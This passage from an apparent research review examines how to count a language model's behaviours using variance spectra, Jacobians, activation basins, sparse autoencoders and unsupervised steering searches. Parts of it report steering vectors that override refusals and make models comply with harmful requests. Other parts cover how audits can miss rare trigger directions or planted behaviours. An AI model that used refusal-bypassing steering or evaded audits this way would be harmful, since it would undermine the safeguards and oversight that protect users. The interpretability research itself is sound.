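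### Variance is not influence

The main objection to counting behaviours with any of these numbers is that activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the output, and barely vary along one that controls it. The toy model used earlier, which adds the first two of its three coordinates to get a formality score, shows both. If the third coordinate has a variance of 100 and the others have 0.01 each, the participation ratio is almost exactly 1, and the one dimension it counts has no effect on the score.

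Li and colleagues tested this in real models by removing the directions with the most variance and measuring accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. Removing the top 10 lowered OLMo-2-7B's score only from 97.0% to 96.6%, and removing the top 50 left it at 97.0%. Keeping only the top 10 reduced the score to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and keeping only the top 50 gave 30.8%. Five other models gave similar results. The model therefore needs information in its lower-variance directions, although this test does not measure changes in tone or caution.

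Wang and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced a layer's activations with zeros, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and then restored the components in order of variance. Recovering 99% of the lost prediction performance required 96.9% of the components (about 3,970 of 4,096) for the residual stream, but only 39.1% for attention outputs.

Models can also perform equally well with different amounts of spread. Oskin trained some models to make every layer's activations readable as a prediction of the next token. Their participation ratio in the earlier phase of the network fell from about 25 to 14, while their scores on three standard tests stayed within the normal range. Other models, with a fixed rotation inserted partway through, had about twice the usual ratio and performed no better.

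A similar result holds for the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after post-training and found their singular values almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behaved differently. Post-training had mostly changed which directions the matrices amplified. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix amplifies certain directions but don't identify those directions, so two models can have the same singular values and behave differently.

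The most worrying direction for an audit is one the model rarely uses. If the activation along it is 10 on one token in a million and zero otherwise, its variance is 0.0001. Including it would barely change any measure in the table, even if that one token caused the model to do something dangerous.

### The spectrum of the Jacobian

The Jacobian J measures influence more directly, because Jv is the first-order change in the output when a researcher adds a small vector v. Its singular values give the size of this change per unit of v along a set of orthogonal directions, starting with the most effective one. These directions can serve as steering vectors. In the toy model, J is the row (1, 1, 0), whose only non-zero singular value is √2, so J has rank 1 however the activations vary.

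The singular values depend on the units, just as variances do. Stretching the residual stream along one axis, and shrinking the weights that read from it to match, would change the singular values without changing the model's outputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that most current models prevent this because each layer first rescales the activation by its length, and only rotations and uniform scaling are compatible with that step. The product JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. It describes how much the output varies because of natural variation at that layer, so it combines variance with influence, but it still gives no weight to a direction that never varies.

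*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports that a language model's whole computation on a single input is nearly equal to a linear map of very low rank. The method records the values of the non-linear parts on that input, such as how much each token attends to the others, and treats them as constants. The remaining computation is linear in the token embeddings. The method works on models from several families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the resulting matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million. Their singular values fell steeply, and the map from the input to a given layer had a lower stable rank for later layers.

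The exact match is less surprising than it sounds. For example, if we treat one of the factors in f(x) = x² as the constant 3, we get the linear function 3x. Both functions equal 9 at x = 3, but the slope of 3x is 3, while the slope of x² at that point is 6. Similarly, the frozen map reproduces the output at one point but doesn't predict how the output responds to a push, which is what matters for steering. Golden notes that the map would be very different even a short distance away. The low rank is a real finding, but most of the published spectra come from one short prompt, and one large singular value can make the stable rank low even if thousands of smaller ones follow it.

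The rank can also be low for each input but high over all inputs together. For example, a model with three coordinates might use only the first on questions about history, only the second on questions about cooking and only the third on questions about law. Its Jacobian would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), depending on the question. Each of these has rank 1, but together they span all three dimensions. Similarly, if a model with 4,096 dimensions used five directions on each input, 820 inputs could be enough to span the whole space. Golden's matrices differ for every input, so the low rank of each one doesn't limit the rank over all inputs.

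Getting a single spectrum for the whole model requires combining the Jacobians. Stacking them keeps every direction that matters on at least one input. Murphy and Brostow average them instead, which keeps directions with a consistent effect but can lose others. For example, if a push raises the score by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its average effect is zero.

Murphy and Brostow used the averaged Jacobian to find, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They transferred these directions from text-only models and Gemma-3-12B into a model that describes images, using a rotation fitted on other words. Adding a transferred direction changed the object that the image-describing model named in 87% of tests. When they limited the rotation to 300 dimensions, the figure fell to 74%. A few hundred dimensions therefore accounted for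 most of this effect, though the test covered only names of objects.

### Basins that absorb small pushes

A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes to an activation, and a model may suppress those changes. Hänni and colleagues cited weak evidence that GPT-2 small does this. Later studies described activation plateaus, regions within which moving the activation barely affects later layers. The effect rises steeply at a plateau's edge.

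Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues published much more detailed evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026). They took an activation from ordinary text and gradually rotated it towards another direction, keeping its length fixed. At each angle they passed it through several layers and measured how fast the output moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the output moved slowly near the original activation and fastest at around 90 degrees from it. On a path between two activations from real text, the output moved slowly near each one and quickly between them. They call the slow regions basins, because the layers bring nearby activations closer together relative to those in the surrounding space.

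They also generated random artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These have the same spectrum, so every spectral measure above would give the same value for both kinds, apart from sampling error. But the models processed them differently. Pairs of artificial activations generally shared one basin, with no fast stretch between them, and at many layers the artificial activations shrank where real ones grew. At the best layer, growth alone separated the two kinds with scores between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spectrum therefore doesn't capture all the structure that affects the computation.

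Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into separate basins along the refusal direction. A single push at one token, strong enough to move the activation into the other basin, made the model refuse a harmless request. The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text, this made 77.9% of next tokens Chinese, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed strength and 82.4% for the best possible strength at each token. The gain over the fixed strength is modest, but it supports the idea that basins affect behaviour. The researchers describe the work as largely exploratory. In some experiments, they removed the preceding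 text to isolate the effect of the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, from that of attention.

Basins make counts based on small pushes unreliable. Suppose that steering at strength α changes the probability of some behaviour to 1/(1 + exp(20 − 4α)). The slope at α = 0 is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, so extrapolating from the Jacobian gives a change in probability of less than one in ten million for a push of strength 10. That push actually makes the behaviour almost certain, because the probability passes one half at α = 5. Counting only directions with large singular values would therefore miss this one.

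Strong pushes can therefore produce effects beyond the d linearly independent ones available to first order. They can also lead to overcounting, because pushes in different directions may end in the same basin. Nor does the number of basins equal the number of behaviours. Finlayson and colleagues found barriers between randomly chosen activations from ordinary text, and two tokens can lie in separate basins even if their behaviour doesn't differ in a way an auditor would care about.

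## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Spectra and Jacobians can show how many dimensions a model uses, but they don't produce a list of meaningful directions to test one at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such a list by breaking a layer's activations down into thousands or even millions of directions, many of which have an obvious meaning, such as adverbs of frequency or references to rugby. The researcher chooses the length of the list before training begins, so it isn't a count of the features in the model.

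### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a language model, usually hundreds of millions of them or more. It has two parts. For an activation h, the encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and the decoder uses z to rebuild the activation as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has M entries, one per latent. Each row of W_enc works like a probe that detects one latent. The matching column of W_dec is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction, and usually has length one. Researchers steer with a latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the residual stream.

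The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. ReLU removes the negative ones, TopK keeps only the k largest, and JumpReLU removes any entry below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. A JumpReLU SAE is trained to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

where λ is the price of each active latent. ReLU SAEs usually penalise the sum of the entries instead, and TopK SAEs don't need a penalty because k already fixes the number of active latents. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds, but it can't change M, which is simply the number of rows in W_enc.

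Sparse autoencoders were applied to small transformers in 2023 and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). By 2025, their dictionaries had grown to millions of latents (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*).

Researchers can choose M freely, as Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models shows. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, the collection includes residual-stream dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, at three levels of sparsity. The number of latents for a given layer therefore depends on which dictionary one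 downloads. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends about 262,000 latents to most people who want to steer or study behavioural traits, but this is advice about convenience, not an estimate of how many traits there are.

### What larger dictionaries add

In 2023, Anthropic researchers found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. If splitting were the only effect of using a larger dictionary, a small dictionary would give a coarse but complete list of the model's features.

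*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE now represents the same thing twice. Latents whose closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, so the researchers used 0.7 as the cut-off.

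One study trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768. In the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller dictionary's 768. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where the latent was active. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete as well as coarse. Still, more than half of the larger dictionary's latents did have a close counterpart in the smaller one.

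Each further doubling of the dictionary lowered the error again:

| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Fall from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 40 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 43 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 6% |

The gains shrink, but there is no size at which they stop and the dictionary looks finished.

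Some of the extra latents are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same with only one active, so the sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary has room. With four properties of three values each, there are 12 latents for the individual values or 81 for the combinations. Both sets describe the same activations, so the number of latents depends on how strongly training rewards sparsity as well as on what the model represents.

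To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given such descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so this result doesn't show that the 49,152 latents are just combinations of 2,304.

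Feature absorption creates a different mismatch. A dictionary might contain a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the activations are sparser if the "lion" latent's direction includes the first-letter information and the general latent stays off. The general latent then appears to detect words that start with L, but it has exceptions that are hard to guess from its description. Ablating it to remove first-letter information would leave that information in place for "lion". Gemma Scope 2 used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption.

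### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, so repeating it with a new random seed is a simple test of whether the features an SAE finds are really there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

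Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found that only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the latents in each, or around 100,000 in total, had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single training run misses interpretable features. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

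How closely SAEs trained with different seeds agree depends heavily on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. Those studies used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents. In their own tests, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK ones, small dictionaries agreed more than large ones, and longer training increased agreement. Absorption is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences between seeds, since longer training also increases absorption.

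Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in no more than 5%. Latents look much more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's results, but the two studies used different models, layer types and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required a match only in the decoder.

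They also found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which barely affected either. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because stable latents fire more than twice as often. The unstable latents mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. If we only want to know what contributes most to ordinary predictions, the latents that change with the seed may not matter much.

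Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents come from a real region of activation space that has no single correct set of directions. They built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently. In such cases, researchers can use an SAE to establish that the plane exists and has two dimensions, but not that it contains 20 features.

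The evidence for the same process in GPT-2 is weaker. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one SAE worked nearly as well on another, so unstable latents from different SAEs tend to point into similar regions. But the effective rank of the unstable directions was around 60% of the model's width, or more than 450 of 768 dimensions, and any two subspaces that large would overlap considerably.

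Greater stability can also come with lower accuracy. A ReLU SAE with 62 active latents per token had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents explained 89%, and 10% of its latents were unstable. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improved the reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable. Training on ten times the usual amount of data still left about 8% of latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the latents from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, but they chose its size, which was again 16,384 latents.

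### Scaling laws and curved features

As M grows, reconstruction error tends to follow a power law, so each doubling of M multiplies the error by about the same factor. Researchers can use this to predict how well a larger SAE will reconstruct activations. The shape of the features determines whether they can also use it to predict how many features the SAE will find.

Michaud and colleagues start with the simple case, in which every feature is either on or off and needs one latent. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The best use of M latents is then to cover the M most common features. The remaining error comes from the rarer features and shrinks in proportion to M^(−α). In this case the dictionary size equals the number of features found so far. The total number can't be read from the error curve, because a power law never reaches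 zero.

Finding rarer features requires a much larger dictionary. With α = 0.5, the value Michaud and colleagues use in a simulation, a dictionary of 1 million latents would have to grow to 100 million to find features 1,000 times rarer than the rarest it now contains.

Curved features complicate this because an SAE can use many latents for one feature. Points on a circle, like the weekdays described earlier, need only two dimensions, but an SAE can reduce its loss by adding latents that each respond to a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss could keep falling until dozens of latents covered it. If the loss on a curved feature falls in proportion to n^(−β) as it receives n latents, and β is smaller than α, the SAE reduces its total loss more by covering common curves more finely than by finding rare features. The number of features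 it discovers then grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many features. In the simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features because nearly all the other latents were spread over a single, very common curved feature. The overall error follows a power law in this case too, so a smooth scaling curve can't show whether new latents are finding new features.

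This may not happen in real models. The artificial circle had a fixed radius, whereas real features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign, so a circle would use about four. They also searched SAEs for Gemma 2 2B for the crowded directions that tiling should produce. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined closely, with 262,000 latents, all those neighbours were inactive on more than 250 million tokens. This is reassuring, but Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true values of α and β.

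### Missing and inactive latents

An SAE with exactly the right number of latents can still learn the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them, each with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3.

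When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The test is demanding because, by the rule given earlier, reading 20 active features with fixed linear probes should take roughly 20² = 400 dimensions, and the data had only 100. But TopK's success in the equal-frequency case shows that the directions could be found. A good reconstruction is therefore not enough evidence that the latents match the features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

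Real SAEs also leave part of each activation unexplained. In GPT-2, the TopK SAEs described above missed about 11% of the variance. Even a small leftover could matter, because a model can depend heavily on directions with little variance, as the experiments on removing principal components showed. McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, among the open problems.

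Latents that never fire make the dictionary size an overestimate of the number of features. How many there are depends on training. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, add a loss term that encourages inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which had 73,728 latents, only about 0.1% were dead, meaning that they fired on fewer than one token in a million. This definition is reasonable for measuring wasted capacity, but it could mislead an auditor, because a latent that detects a secret trigger phrase might fire on only one token in ten million and would count as dead.

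### How many latents change behaviour

A latent can detect something reliably without giving any control over the output. Arad and colleagues scored latents on both detection and control. A latent's input score is high if the words that activate it are also the words its decoder direction points to in the model's vocabulary. Its output score is high if amplifying the latent makes those words more likely.

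One latent in an early layer had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in a late layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 for the word "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, but few latents had both.

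Their random sample comes closest to showing what share of a whole dictionary affects the output. About 60% of latents had output scores below 0.01, which leaves 40% with at least a slight effect on the words tested. In a dictionary of 16,384, that would be about 6,500 latents per layer on average. This is nearly three times the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, so they can't all have linearly independent effects, at least for small pushes. If the share stayed the same in a dictionary four times as large, the number would rise to about 26,000 without any change to the model.

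The share is much higher for latents that researchers select with a behaviour in mind. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) chose latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that had a measurable effect on the output. They then measured how strongly they had to push each latent, up to a fixed maximum, to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

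| Model and layer | Latents in dictionary | Latents tested | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 100 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 100 | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 100 | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 75 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 100 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 | 100% |

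These percentages can't be applied to the whole dictionary, because the selection removed more than 98% of the latents before the test. Khan and colleagues also didn't test random directions of the same strength, so it is unclear how many of the 300 successes in Llama depended on those particular latents. Even if all of them did, the 300 directions would all change the same behaviour.

Khan and colleagues also found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary usually needed smaller pushes. The correlation was modest, reaching −0.55 at its strongest, in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They attribute it to overlap between decoder directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of strength 4 along one also moves the activation by 2 along the other. Neighbours that promote the same behaviour then add to the effect, so the latents that are easiest to steer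 with may also be the least independent.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) provides further evidence that splitting inflates the count. Researchers usually choose latents for steering by ranking them on how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, but the top-ranked latents did not steer best. Latents that pointed in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour, including ones produced by splitting, tended to steer about equally well.

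The number of latents behind a single fact can also vary with the type of SAE. Hoang and colleagues used three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In each SAE, they searched for the smallest set of latents that could change which country the model assigned to a city without changing the language or continent it assigned. The search selected 12,900 latents for this edit in the ReLU SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 in the TopK SAE.

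As mentioned earlier, few latents shift the output in a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues found that this applies even to latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in. The effects of these latents were more orderly than those of latents involved in copying or following a rule, but usually still ran in several directions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) likewise found that the same push on a latent can have inconsistent effects in different contexts and disturb unrelated features. Some of the worst latents could be screened out in advance, but the best screening method differed from model to model.

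Even the sign of a steering effect can be hard to predict. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared scores computed from activations with the measured effects of steering in four models. For the latents with the largest scores, the typical score was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. The score had the wrong sign in 50% of cases in the first model, which is no better than chance, and in 43%, 21% and 40% of cases in the other three.

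Labels can mislead for a similar reason. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined latents that seemed, from the texts that activated them most, to detect a model's reminders that it is an AI. As steering increased, their effect changed to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. A test at a single strength would have found only one of each latent's two behaviours.

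### Comparisons with simpler methods and random directions

If SAE latents were the model's own units of behaviour, one might expect them to make unusually good steering vectors. In AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), a model has to follow an instruction while a steering method pushes it towards a concept. Another language model grades the text for the presence of the concept, fluency and how well it follows the instruction, and AxBench combines the three grades into one score. The table shows scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers, including scores from a later rerun by Arad and colleagues.

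| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned steering method) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

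In the original AxBench results, SAEs did worse than a simple difference of means. Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used poorly chosen latents, and their best scores are about three times as high. However, at layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement came before they filtered out any latents. They suggest differences in the sampled instructions or instability in the grading model as possible reasons. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail it, so the filtered scores cover fewer concepts than the scores for other methods.

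*Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. But removing the output score from its selection procedure made little difference, which casts doubt on how much that score explains. The paper also raises the possibility that the grading model favours some steering methods more than human judges would. Well-chosen SAE latents can evidently be competitive steering vectors, although prompting still scores by far the highest in the table.

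Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the learned directions matter. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with fixed random decoder directions, so that only the encoder could learn which ones to use. In a looser version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. On a test that edits facts about cities, ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, the looser version up to 0.78, and the fully fixed version 0.57 to 0.62. On a test of how well a language model could describe what activates each latent, the looser version scored 0.88 and an ordinary SAE 0.90.

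The looser version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, a large change in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The fully fixed version is the stricter control. It did noticeably worse at editing, but still well enough to show that some success on this test comes from having a huge number of directions to choose from. The test also trains a mask that can select many latents at once, so it is weak evidence about any single latent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgement of SAEs themselves.

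Other comparisons favour learned dictionaries more clearly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a learned dictionary of 131,072 latents beat a random one of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 tests and tied in the other. The tests involved matching equivalent items, such as mathematical statements or terms in different languages, so they measured what latents detect, not how latents affect the model's behaviour.

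*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on one astronomy model and steered it with each at the same strength. All 15 beat a random direction, but only two beat a difference-of-means direction. Three dictionaries that differed only in their random seed scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, and reconstruction quality didn't predict which ones would steer well. If language models behave similarly, the number of latents that pass a steering test would depend on the seed as well as the dictionary's size.

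*Steering grids*, which ran a random control in three language models, found three nearly orthogonal latents that could each be suppressed without much harm. Suppressing all three together made the model produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks, while random directions that changed the activations by the same amount did not. The three latents therefore have an effect, but they can substitute for one another, so someone who tested the dictionary one latent at a time would have missed it.

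## Searching for steering vectors without labels

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from ordinary text, so it can miss a direction that ordinary text never uses. A researcher can search more directly by pushing a model's activations in many directions and keeping those with the largest effects, without first naming a behaviour or collecting examples of it. Such searches have found vectors for step-by-step reasoning, for replying in Vietnamese and for treating every question as one about the video game Minecraft. However, the researcher chooses how many vectors a search returns, and many of them do nothing notable or repeat one another's effects.

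### Maximising the downstream change

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search that researchers now call MELBO, after the title's initials. The researcher picks a prompt, a source layer early in the model and a target layer further on. At the source layer, the method adds a vector Rv to the residual stream at every token, where v has length one and R is a fixed strength. It then adjusts v to make the activations at the target layer differ as much as possible from their usual values. The simplest version maximises

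Σₜ ‖zₜ(Rv) − zₜ(0)‖²

where zₜ(Rv) is the target layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. The gap between the layers is deliberate. Mack and Turner suggest that early layers work out what a prompt means, middle layers form a plan for the reply and the last layers choose the words. An early push that still has a large effect much later has probably changed the plan.

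The search starts from a random vector v and improves it in small steps until no small change helps. The objective has many local peaks, so different starting points can lead to different vectors. Researchers hope that different peaks correspond to different behaviours. To get more variety, they can also require each new vector to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Mack and Turner found this requirement especially useful in larger models.

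The earlier toy model, which adds the first two of its three coordinates to get a formality score, shows how this requirement affects the count. The search would first return (1, 1, 0)/√2, because no other vector of length one changes the score as much. The first two coordinates of any vector orthogonal to that one sum to zero, so the second and third vectors would have no effect, and the search would count one working direction. Yet all three vectors in the orthogonal set given earlier raise the score.

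If R is too small, the model only rewords its usual reply, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In most of the cases they tried, Mack and Turner found a value in between that gave varied but fluent text. Within that workable range, they expect a larger R to give more varied but less meaningful behaviours, so the number of vectors that seem to work depends partly on R.

### What the search found

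Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single harmful request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Of the four they singled out, two made the model comply, one made it treat the request as a question about Minecraft, and one made it treat the request as a question about Dungeons & Dragons. These effects carried over to other prompts. For instance, when asked how to tame a cat, the model with the Minecraft vector gave instructions for the game. Subtracting either of the vectors that overrode refusal made the model decline to explain how to tie shoes.

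The Minecraft vector also made the model give the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, although the model answered correctly without the vector when the question mentioned Minecraft.

The effect of steering was easier to measure on arithmetic problems. The model, Qwen-1.8B, was a base model, so its developers had not yet trained it to follow instructions. The prompt gave one problem and its answer, without the working, and then a second problem, such as (5 + 6) × (2 + 7). Without steering, the model answered immediately and was right 11% of the time. Seven of 32 vectors made it write out its reasoning, and one of those seven raised its accuracy on new problems to 63%. The model could evidently already reason in steps, but the prompt alone did not make it do so.

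In another experiment, Mack and Turner planted behaviours in a model. The search found two crude ones with 100 vectors but never found a subtler one. Its results don't show when a behaviour has been missed. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* also notes that MELBO may find behaviours that nobody thought to look for, but doesn't guarantee finding a particular one.

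*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student project, repeated the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Qwen-14B-Chat. The students trained 128 vectors on a harmful request and found "several" that matched recognisable behaviours. Three vectors each made the model reply in a different language (Vietnamese, German and Chinese), two made it respond like a mental-health helpline, and at least one weakened its refusals. The students did not find a Minecraft vector.

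The students also tested many values of R. Values from 0.7 to 0.75 scored best on one automatic measure, which matched the students' own impression of the text. The replies began to lose coherence above 0.55 and were mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. The measure was an odd choice because it gave higher scores when different vectors produced similar replies, which would normally indicate less variety.

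### The comparison with random vectors

The search is useful only if the vectors it finds change the model's behaviour more often than random vectors of the same length do. Mack and Turner report that random vectors usually produced a dull rewording of the normal reply, if they changed anything, and were not interesting at any value of R. They describe this as a subjective impression.

A random push does so little because, in a high-dimensional space, it is usually almost perpendicular to any particular direction. In 5,120 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the two is typically about 0.014, so a random push of length R moves the activation only about 0.014R along that direction. Even if a model responds to many directions, a random vector is unlikely to line up well with any of them, and the activation plateaus described earlier absorb small changes.

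Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made the comparison quantitative. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards single directions and towards mixtures of two, and measured how much rotation was needed before the second-to-last layer responded strongly. If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, an equal mixture needs the same rotation as a single direction, once each direction is scaled by the model's sensitivity to it. If the model responds to specific directions, the mixture needs more rotation.

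They summarise the result with an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and higher in the second. An equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does, which gives the last column of the table.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
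| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
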